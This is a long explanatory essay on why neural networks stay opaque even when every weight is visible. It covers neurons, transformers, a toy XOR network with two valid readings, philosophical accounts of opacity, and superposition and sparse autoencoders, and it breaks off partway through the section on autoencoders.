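# The Black-Box Problem in Deep Learning: Why Knowing Every Computation Does Not Tell Us What the Units Mean or What Causes What

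## What is open to inspection in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure sets by working through examples. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of computation between input and output, and it is the technique behind current image recognition, speech recognition and chatbots. People often call these systems black boxes because some aspects of how they work remain obscure, even though anyone who has the weights can look at every number inside.

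### Neurons, layers and training

The basic part of a neural network is the neuron, which *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes as a unit that takes in values from several other units and outputs one number. A simple neuron does this in just two steps. It first multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies a fixed function, the nonlinearity, to this weighted sum to produce its activation. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights of −1 and 2 and a bias of −0.5, inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give −0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the activation is 1.1. If the two inputs are swapped, the sum is −1.0 and the activation is 0.

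A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. Without the nonlinearity, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The network's inputs and outputs have agreed meanings. The inputs might be the brightnesses of pixels, and the outputs might be scores for the digits 0 to 9. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their neurons are called hidden units. The image classifier that started the boom in 2012 had nine layers, 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights (Marcus, 2018, *Deep Learning*).

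Nobody types in 60 million weights. Training starts from random values and proceeds by gradient descent. The network computes an output for an example, and a formula, the loss, measures how far this output is from the right one. For a digit classifier, the right output is the digit that a person has written down next to the image. For a language model, it is the word that actually comes next in some existing text. An algorithm called back-propagation then works out, for every weight at once, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight rose slightly. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

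new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The program repeats this over a very large number of examples until the loss stops falling by much.

The loss depends on the hidden units only through the output. The training program does not assign any hidden unit a role, such as detecting horizontal strokes. It adjusts each unit's weights to lower the loss, given the current values of all the other weights. Some hidden units do end up responding to something recognisable, such as horizontal lines in Marcus's example, but a person has to discover this by studying the trained network. The algorithm that takes inputs to outputs also develops during training, without a designer who could explain it, as Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*.

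A neuron's number is an arbitrary storage position within its layer. If an engineer swaps neurons 212 and 40 in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still gives the same output for every input.

### The transformer

Much of the research on what goes on inside networks now concerns language models, and the usual design for these is the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table supplies a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token in the text, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every later layer adds its output to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. Arora,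 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the stream, a is the output of an attention block and m is the output of an MLP block. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a network of plain neurons.) Since the only operation on the stream is addition, a layer can delete something from it only by adding the negative of what is there. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and from these scores come the probabilities for the next token. The stream is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones.

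Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head assigns proportions that add up to 1 to that position and the earlier ones. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. For example, Arora and colleagues use the test phrase "The secretaries near the cars", which should be followed by "have" and not "has". The model predicts the next word at the position of "cars", but the verb must agree with "secretaries", three words back. The rest of the transformer processes each position separately, so only attention can bring the information that "secretaries" is plural to the position of "cars".

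The hidden neurons are in the MLP blocks. A block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, by the estimate of Elhage and colleagues. In most recent open models these neurons are of a gated type, a little more complicated than the one described above. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out how one works. Let x be the stream at some position, after a rescaling step. The neuron has two weight vectors on its input side, a gate vector g and a second vector u, and its activation is

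SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The dot in g·x stands for the same weighted sum as before, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large and positive, close to zero when z is large and negative, and dips slightly below zero in between. So g·x works roughly as a gate, and u·x is the quantity that passes through when the gate is open.

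The neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed vector v and adds the product to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) also describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Because v is fixed, a single neuron can move the stream only along the line of v, and the input determines how far and in which direction.

Both factors can be positive or negative, which gives four cases:

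| g·x | u·x | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | adds a lot of v |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | subtracts a lot of v |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracts a little of v |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | adds a little of v |

For the older ReLU neuron, it was enough to ask what makes the activation large. That is not enough for gated neurons, and can mislead, because the four cases can serve quite different functions in the same neuron (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026, *GLUScope*). For example, one neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that this neuron's gate opens only when the activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its vector. The sign has no meaning of its own, because reversing every entry of u and of v changes the activation's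 sign but leaves the neuron's effect on the stream exactly the same.

### Directions, bases and polysemantic neurons

The activations of a layer, like the residual stream, form a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the coordinates. The dot product of a direction and a vector measures how strongly the direction is present in the vector, and Gerstner and Schütze count a direction as present when the result is well above zero. A single neuron is a special case, the direction with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others. Some directions in the stream are easy to interpret because of their place in the network. The final matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and adding more of the vector for "review" to the stream at the end raises the score of "review".

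A basis is a choice of axes, and a vector's coordinates depend on it as a map reference depends on the grid. The choice is arbitrary for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. This works because the layers read the stream through dot products, and a dot product stays the same when both vectors rotate together. There is therefore no more reason to expect meaning in coordinate 17 of the stream than in any weighted combination of coordinates.

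Hidden neurons are different, because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Two ReLU neurons with weighted sums of 1 and −1 have activations of 1 and 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the same point has coordinates 0 and −1.41. ReLU turns both into 0, and no later rotation can recover the lost information. The neurons are therefore said to form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture distinguishes their axes from others and may encourage training to align features with them. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is probably why they needed far fewer parts to account for a model's behaviour when they used MLP activations instead of the MLP's output to the stream. This alignment is not guaranteed, however, and a privileged axis need not represent a single concept.

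Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, although Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread such cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept.

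### Addresses without names

In Marcus's example of an ordinary program, a programmer who needs to keep track of the latest keystroke creates a variable and calls it something like "last_character_typed". The name records what the programmer intended the variable to hold, and the programmer also wrote the code that keeps the name accurate. A reader who doubts the name can search for every place where the program changes the variable. Marcus writes that developers can identify a quantity in a neural network only by its location, such as the activity of the i-th node in layer j. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) likewise defines a neuron by an index, two input weight vectors and one output weight vector. The "John" neuron above is labelled "L28 n2760", meaning neuron 2,760 of layer 28. The model has 458,752 such neurons, and none had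 a description when training ended.

A person with full access to a network can read every weight and, for any chosen input, every activation, to as many decimal places as the computer stores. They can also check an activation by hand. The stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is 4,096 numbers long, so the two dot products behind one activation take 8,192 multiplications, which someone with a calculator could finish within a week. Duede therefore grants that deep networks are fully transparent in a plain mathematical sense, even when they have billions of weights.

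Access also allows experiments. Researchers can set a neuron to any value, run the later layers, and compare the new output with the old. The simplest change is to set the activation to zero. Arora and colleagues mostly substitute the neuron's average activation over a set of texts, because the later layers may never receive a zero in normal use. They do this to all the neurons outside a small chosen group and then measure whether the model still gives "have" a higher probability than "has". The note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions that researchers removed objects such as trees and windows from generated images by switching off neurons in the image generator. Researchers can also edit a single weight and rerun the network on identical input as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

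Anyone who has the weights can do all of this. For an open-weight model such as Llama, that means anyone who downloads it; for a closed commercial model, it means the developer and anyone the developer gives access to. But the developer is not much better able than others to read what the numbers mean. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) work at the AI company Anthropic and have full access to its Claude models. They write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations hold rich information about a model's computations but, as lists of raw numbers, are opaque to a human reader. Anthropic also writes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that it knows the mathematics of a trained network exactly but does not know why those operations result in the network's behaviour.

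A network can thus be computationally transparent, meaning that we can read and recalculate every number in it, without being semantically transparent, which would require knowing what its hidden quantities stand for. A complete record of the arithmetic is also not enough for causal transparency, which would require knowing which humanly meaningful variables inside the network produce its output, and how.

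## Why the arithmetic settles neither meanings nor causes

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how a person can have every number and still lack a settled account of what the numbers stand for. Let the inputs x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

Here h1 and h2 are the hidden neurons and y is the output. Only four inputs are possible, so the network's entire behaviour fits in a small table. The last two columns give two ways of interpreting the hidden neurons.

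| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | As logic: at least one? both? | As addition: count, carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no, no | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes, no | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes, no | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | yes, yes | 2, 1 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function exclusive-or.

### Two readings of the same numbers

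On the logic reading, a neuron above zero means "true" and a neuron at zero means "false". Then h1 stands for "at least one input is on", h2 stands for "both inputs are on", and the output stands for "at least one, but not both". The weight of −2 implements the "not both" part, because it makes h2 cancel h1's value of 2 when both inputs are on.

On the addition reading, the network adds two binary digits, x1 and x2. Here h1 is the count of ones, and h2 is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when the digits add up to two (10 in binary). The output is the digit that stays in the original column. The weight on h2 is −2 because a carry is worth two.

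Both readings agree with every entry in the table. Someone might reasonably prefer addition because it gives the value 2 a meaning of its own, whereas on the logic reading 1 and 2 both mean "true". But that preference depends on how much a good label should account for, which can't be determined from the table. A third description is beyond dispute because it repeats the formula: h1 is the sum of the inputs, and h2 is the amount by which the sum exceeds 1. However, this description doesn't explain what the network is for.

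Some of the numbers are arbitrary in any case. For any positive c, ReLU(c·z) equals c·ReLU(z), so one can halve the weights going into h1 and double the weight coming out:

y = 2·ReLU(0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2) − 2·h2

This network gives the same output as the original for every input, but its first hidden neuron now takes the values 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The label "share of the inputs that are on" fits these values very well, while "count" is no longer literally correct. The neuron is still twice as active for two inputs as for one, so a label can still describe that proportion after rescaling. The order of h1 and h2 is also arbitrary, as is the order of neurons in any layer.

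The network's weights don't determine what x1 and x2 stand for. Suppose they are the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, with 1 for "up", and y is the state of the lamp. The same weights could also detect a disagreement between two votes. If an electrician rewires the switches so that 1 means "down", the lamp works as before, because exactly one switch is up whenever exactly one is down. But h2, which used to be 1 when both switches were up, is now 1 when neither is. Its label has to change from "both up" to "neither up", even though every weight is the same and the table above is still correct.

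Reading the weights rules out some labels for h1 but leaves more than one possible. A different network computes the same function with g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = g1 + g2. In this network, g1 is active only when x1 alone is on, and g2 only when x2 alone is on. The two networks give the same outputs on all four inputs, but their weights differ, so anyone who reads the weights can reject "only the first input is on" as a label for h1. Setting the hidden neurons to new values by hand may narrow the choice further, as those who tie meaning to causal role hope.

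### What kind of knowledge is missing

Philosophical work on this problem usually starts from Paul Humphreys, who introduced the term "epistemic opacity" while writing about computer simulations. Humphreys calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik 2019) takes these to be the elements that a person could cite to explain the system's output or some other step in how it works. Zednik observes that developers normally have all the parameter values, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. A system can therefore be opaque to someone who knows every parameter value. Opacity also varies with the person. A bank employee who types loan applications into a risk model needs to know what the income and address fields are, while an engineer who wants to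 improve the model needs to know about the variables between input and output.

Zednik accepts that one system can have several legitimate explanations. For example, one can explain a computer's state by the magnetisation of its hardware, by strings of binary digits, or by the goal that such a string represents. This works well for explanations at different levels, but less well for h1, where "at least one" and "count" both answer the same question about what the number stands for.

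Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides the missing knowledge differently. Functional transparency, also called algorithmic transparency, is knowledge of the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. A person can have any of these without the others. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the equipment on balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the error.

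Creel also explains why tracing every step of a computation is not enough to make it transparent. Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. Creel replies that no program would be opaque by this standard, because the path of any program can be traced in principle. Checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and someone who finished might still not see how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result. Creel says the same of someone who follows an image through every neuron of a network to its classification.

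By these standards, the exclusive-or network is about as transparent as a program can be. We know its rule and how the weights implement it, and we can check every run. The only doubt is whether "at least one but not both" and "the last digit of the sum" are two algorithms or one. Creel's scheme does not resolve this, because it concerns how a program produces its outputs, and two people can agree about that while disagreeing about what h1 stands for.

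Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, addresses the question of meaning more directly by comparing networks with ordinary statistical models. In a linear regression, nearly every variable corresponds to something observed. In a network, people assign such meanings only to the inputs and outputs. For example, one input might be a height in centimetres, another a weight in kilograms, and the output points per game. Nobody has assigned meanings to the hidden units in between. Duede concludes that scientists should treat a network as a highly idealised model whose parts need not match parts of the thing it models. The argument rests mostly on the weakness of the evidence for anything richer, so later evidence could overturn it. Duede also mentions a related account by Zerilli, which depends on whether people can find a system intelligible and fathom it.

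Humphreys later named the problem of meaning "representational opacity", and Ratti (2026) explains it in detail in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. The problem has two sources. A network's representations are implicit, meaning that finding out what they refer to requires some inference or transformation, and often nobody knows which. They are also distributed, meaning that many neurons help represent one feature and each neuron helps represent many. Ratti contrasts this with psychiatry, where specialists can choose a feature, such as the thickness of the cortex, before measuring it on brain scans. When a network has constructed the features, researchers start with the numbers and must look for a name, and Humphreys allows that some of these features may correspond to nothing in familiar language.

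Distributed representation cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the exclusive-or network, h1 and h2 can each be described simply and separately under either reading, yet there are still two readings.

Several recent papers draw a line between two kinds of opacity. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on models that make predictions from measurements over time, credit the distinction to Facchini and Termine and to Boge. Structural opacity is a lack of understanding of a model's mathematical and computational structure. Semantic opacity is present when one cannot express the model's steps in terms of variables that are meaningful to experts in the field. Their example is an engineer whose model predicts equipment failure from temperature readings. The model might update its hidden state z by a simple linear rule,

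z(t+1) = A·z(t)

where A is a fixed matrix. The engineer can follow this easily, but the entries of z may have nothing to do with overheating, wear or anything else an engineer thinks about. Another model might have separate variables for temperature, thermal stress and wear, and connect them through a dense neural network. The engineer could then read off the value of each variable but could not see how they had influenced one another.

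Boge's own terms are different. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises them as a distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it has learned. For the exclusive-or network, a complete log of training would remove the uncertainty about how it learns, because it would show each weight moving from its random starting value to its final one. The log would not help determine whether h2 is a veto or a carry.

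### Three meanings of "causal relations"

Each neuron's effect on the next layer follows from the network's weights, and anyone with the weights can test it. For instance, holding h2 at 0 while both inputs are 1 changes the output from 0 to 2. The same is true in a network with billions of weights, although there are many more effects to test. The complaint that a network's causal relations are hidden is therefore false if it is about neurons, but people can mean other things by it.

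More often people want to know how meaningful variables inside the model cause the output, such as why the staircase lamp is off when both switches are up. On the logic reading, it is off because "both switches are up" overrides "at least one switch is up". On the addition reading, it is off because the carry subtracts two from a count of two. In both readings h1 raises the output and h2 lowers it, but h1 and h2 stand for different variables. A causal statement of this kind therefore depends on how the units are labeled, and any uncertainty about the labels carries over to the statement.

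*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) gives formal definitions that reflect this order. A model is semantically opaque to a user if its decisions rest on features that have no interpretable meaning for that user. It is causally opaque to a user who cannot understand the inner causal structure of its decision-making. Causal opacity depends partly on semantic opacity, according to the paper. Knowing what the features mean is still not enough, as the engineer's second model shows. D'Elia (2025) argues in *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics* that equations between meaningless features do little to make a model understandable, and that naming the features has limited value if what the model does with them stays obscure.

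These definitions depend heavily on what "interpretable" and "understand" mean, as the exclusive-or network shows. A user who adopts the logic reading and a user who adopts the addition reading both have meaningful features and can follow how those features produce the output. By the definitions, the network is semantically and causally transparent to both users, even though they disagree about what it is doing. A network can therefore be transparent to a user who has picked only one of several possible readings, or even a wrong one. For transparency to count as an achievement, there must be a further test of whether the reading is right.

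A third complaint concerns the world outside the model. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues call a model causally reliable if the structure of its decision-making is consistent with the causal mechanisms behind whatever it predicts. Their example of coloured digits shows that this is separate from opacity. A model receives a picture of a coloured digit, identifies its number and colour, and uses both to predict whether the digit is odd or even. A person can easily read the model's structure, in which one arrow runs from number to parity and another from colour to parity. But painting a 7 green does not affect whether 7 is odd. The model is therefore causally unreliable, but a person can notice the mistake because the model is causally transparent.

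The paper also reports an experiment of this kind, in which every odd digit in the training images was green and every even digit was red or blue. In the test images, the even digits were green. Every model compared, including the paper's own, learned the false connection and did badly on the test. The researchers then corrected the models' intermediate variables by hand. Supplying the true colour helped none of the models, but supplying the true number helped the paper's own model most, raising its accuracy to about 90%, because that model no longer had an arrow from colour to parity. A statistical procedure had found the arrow in the training data, and the system had removed it after querying a language model about whether colour and parity were causally related. Removing the arrow relied on knowledge about numbers and colours that the training images alone could not have supplied, since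 colour did predict parity in them.

Claims about a model's variables are easily mistaken for claims about the world. Duede separates model-directed interpretation, which explains how a model arrives at its outputs, from world-directed interpretation, which treats its inner workings as information about the thing it models. One of Duede's cases is a network that predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat that a compound absorbs or gives off as it forms. The researchers who built it saw that activations in the first layer grouped the chemical elements by their position in the periodic table, and that later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned "essential domain knowledge". Duede objects that they assumed what they needed to show. A layer is a mathematical function of the layer before it, but this does not show that the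 concepts of one layer build on those of the last, or that the layers contain concepts at all.

Duede is perhaps too severe here. If the first layer's activations group the elements as chemists do, that is some evidence that the layer carries information about chemical families. It is much weaker evidence that the later layers use this information as the researchers supposed, and no evidence that atoms interact by the steps the network computes.

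### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

Many neuroscientists believe that their main obstacle is a lack of data, and that complete recordings would let them work out how a brain processes information. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 chip. This chip and the near-identical 6507 ran early home machines such as the Apple I and Atari's games console. Another team had reconstructed the wiring of the 6502's 3,510 transistors from photographs of the silicon. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording had it start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and studied each as if it were an animal's behaviour.

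In a lesion study, researchers test what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games and not for others. Disabling some of these stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might claim to have found a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". Jonas and Kording call this result "grossly misleading". These transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits, and testing a different set of games would probably have singled out different transistors.

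They also measured how often each transistor switched on as a function of the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, much as neuroscientists look for cells that respond to particular stimuli. A few transistors showed strong, clear preferences for certain brightness levels, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly related to pixel brightness. Their apparent preferences probably reflect differences between stages of the game.

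Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly identified some connections, such as the influence of the registers (the chip's small internal stores) on the accumulator, which holds results. But it also indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*. The method with the best results compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, which the researchers compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method found these real variables without anyone looking for them in particular. Even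 so, Jonas and Kording felt they had learned little about how the chip processes information.

Their standard for understanding was the explanation of a chip that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which might make the arithmetic unit add the values in two registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An engineer can describe the same few transistors as a gate that detects "both inputs are on" or as the part of an adder that produces the carry. These descriptions are easy to reconcile because the chip's designers chose the gate to serve the adder and decided that the voltages would represent numbers, but nobody made such decisions for the exclusive-or network.

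Jonas and Kording concede in advance some of the points that defenders of the methods make. The experiments were crude, partly because all three games use most of the chip's functions at once. They accept that lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. The method that compresses activity into patterns could find only linear relationships. They describe their work as a check on the naive use of classic techniques. A processor also differs from a brain in its design and in how its parts behave, so they urge caution in generalising from one to the other.

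The failure of standard analyses on the chip does not simply carry over to neural networks. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and the program in memory determines whether it runs *Donkey Kong* or *Pitfall*, so a transistor was never likely to have a role specific to one game. A trained network has no separate program. Its abilities are all in its weights, so switching off one of its neurons could well reveal more than disabling a transistor does. The study does show, more narrowly, that a complete record of a system and unlimited freedom to experiment on it do not guarantee that standard analyses will find the variables needed to understand it. The researchers could recognise the "*Donkey Kong* transistor" as a mistake only because they already knew how the chip worked, whereas someone studying a trained network has no designer's diagram to compare it with.

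### Whether the trouble is only size

One objection is that networks are opaque only because they are big. Humphreys's early work supports this, since it attributes a simulation's opacity to its having more steps than a human can follow. So do Beisbart and Räz, who write that humans cannot follow a deep network's computations "within reasonable time" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder). Creel discusses a similar test from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, under which a model is transparent if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. If size is the only problem, better tools and more patience should solve it.

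The exclusive-or network passes Lipton's test in under a minute but still has two readings, so a network need not be large for its meaning to be uncertain. Doboszewski and Elder report that Søgaard examines five properties of deep networks as possible sources of opacity, including size and nonlinearity, and the exclusive-or network is nonlinear. The microprocessor also counts against the objection. It has 3,510 transistors, fewer than the number of coordinates in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet complete data on every transistor did not yield the engineers' account.

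The toy network is ambiguous partly because it is so small. A larger network would supply more evidence about what its units mean. If h2 fed into a second pair of neurons that handled the next column of digits, "carry" would become a much better label than "veto". Inputs other than 0 and 1 would also help. When x1 and x2 are both 0.5, h1 is 1, which makes sense as a total but very little sense as the answer to "is at least one input on?". Someone who thinks size is the problem can also answer that the ambiguity in the toy network is harmless, because both readings predict the same four outputs.

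This answer has some force. A large network gives an investigator far more to look through, but it also surrounds each neuron with far more context that can provide evidence for or against a label. But the answer changes the subject from following the computation to collecting evidence for a label. A reader with unlimited time and a perfect memory who worked through every calculation in a large language model would know exactly which weighted sum each neuron computes and what it adds to the stream, which is equivalent to knowing that h1 is the sum of the inputs. The reader could predict the output for any text and would still have to decide what to call neuron 2,760 of layer 28, and on what grounds.

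## The view that meaning lies in directions across many neurons

Many researchers think that networks store concepts as directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and that a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated patterns. If so, a single neuron may have no meaning of its own, much as a letter of the alphabet has none.

### From patterns to directions

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, argued in the 1980s for distributed representations, in which each thing has its own pattern of activity across neurons it shares with other things. The alternative is a local code, which gives each thing its own neuron. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten things with a local code and 1,024 with a distributed one. Similar things can also have similar patterns. If "cat" and "dog" share most of their active neurons, much of what the network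 learns about cats will carry over to dogs, because the learning changes the weights of the shared neurons.

Patterns of this kind can collide when a network has to represent two things at once. If one thing switches on the first two of four neurons and another switches on the last two, both together look the same as a thing whose pattern is all four. The modern version of the view reduces this problem by giving each concept a direction and letting directions add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activations of a layer as

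h = x1·W1 + x2·W2 + …

where W1 is the direction for the first concept and x1 is how strongly that concept is present. The best-known evidence comes from the vectors that language models learn for words. If one takes the vector for "king", subtracts the one for "man" and adds the one for "woman", the result lies close to the vector for "queen", as if the difference between male and female were the same direction for royalty as for everyone else.

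One reason to expect training to produce directions is that a neuron's weighted sum can read a concept stored as a direction in a single step, whereas other formats may take several layers to decode. The claim is only about how the network stores a concept after computing it. Deciding whether a sentence is sarcastic may take many layers of nonlinear computation, even if the network stores the result as one number along one direction.

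### Three features in two dimensions

In a space of two dimensions, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. (A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents.) The simplest interesting case has three features in a plane, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

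A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose A stands for French text, B for baseball and C for computer code. Each feature's readout is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction.

| Active features | Stored vector | Readout for A | Readout for B | Readout for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
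| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two readouts are negative, so a ReLU sets them to zero and recovers the right answer exactly. When two are active, the ReLU still picks out the right two, but at half their true strength. When all three are active, they cancel and the information is lost. Elhage and colleagues call this unwanted overlap "interference".

Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Let each feature be 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the others, and let the error be the sum of the squared differences between the true values and the readouts after ReLU. The error is 0 with one active feature, 0.5 with two and 3 with three, so on average it is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to drop C, which means giving A and B an axis each and always guessing the average value for C. This has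 an average error of p(1 − p). The triangle has the smaller error when p is below one third. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle's error is more than twice that of dropping C. If each is present one time in a hundred, dropping C has about 65 times the triangle's error. Most concepts are rare in this sense. For example, few texts are in French, and few are about baseball.

The two coordinates of this space look confusing when we study them separately. The first is 1 for French text and −0.5 for both baseball and code. The second is 0 for French, 0.87 for baseball and −0.87 for code. A researcher might look for something that baseball and code have in common, but they share a value on the first coordinate only because three topics had to fit into two dimensions. This is how the hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons.

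Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements without help. They had small networks compress 20 made-up features into five dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Networks without a ReLU at the output never did this. In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself by the formula

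D = |W|² / (sum over all features j of the squared overlap of Wj with W's direction)

For our triangle this gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so three features exactly fill two dimensions.

These experiments prove that superposition can happen, but they use artificial data built from separate, rare features. They cannot show that language or images consist of such features, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. The compressed layer also has no nonlinearity, so its coordinates resemble those of the residual stream more than they resemble neurons. However, another small experiment found that networks can calculate absolute values while the features are in superposition, which suggests that computation could also be spread across neurons in this way.

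### Looking for a concept chosen in advance

If concepts are directions, a researcher who has a concept in mind can look for its direction with a linear probe. For the concept "French text", the researcher collects French and non-French passages, runs the model on them, and records the vector h at one layer for each passage. A simple training procedure then finds a direction w and a constant b that make

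w·h + b

positive for the French passages and negative for the others. If this works on new passages as well, w is a candidate for the model's "French" direction. An even simpler recipe is to average the vectors for the French passages and subtract the average of the others.

Concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a test of whether the direction matters to the output. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers first fit a probe that separates pictures of striped things from random pictures. They then calculate the share of zebra pictures whose "zebra" score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the "striped" direction.

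Probes take little compute, but each one measures only the concept that a researcher thought of. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a probe can also succeed by detecting information that is present in the activations but that the model never uses. For example, a probe might tell from a language model's activations whether a text mentions a Tuesday, even when nothing the model goes on to write depends on the day.

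### Sparse autoencoders

To find directions without choosing the concepts first, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(E·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + d

Each column of the matrix D is one learned direction, and the corresponding entry of z is how much of it to use. There are more entries in z than in h, but training pushes most of them to zero for any particular input. It does this by minimising

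|h − ĥ|² + λ·(z1 + z2 + z3 + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The standard design penalises the sum of the features' strengths rather than the number of active features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this is because the number stays the same when a strength changes slightly, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it.

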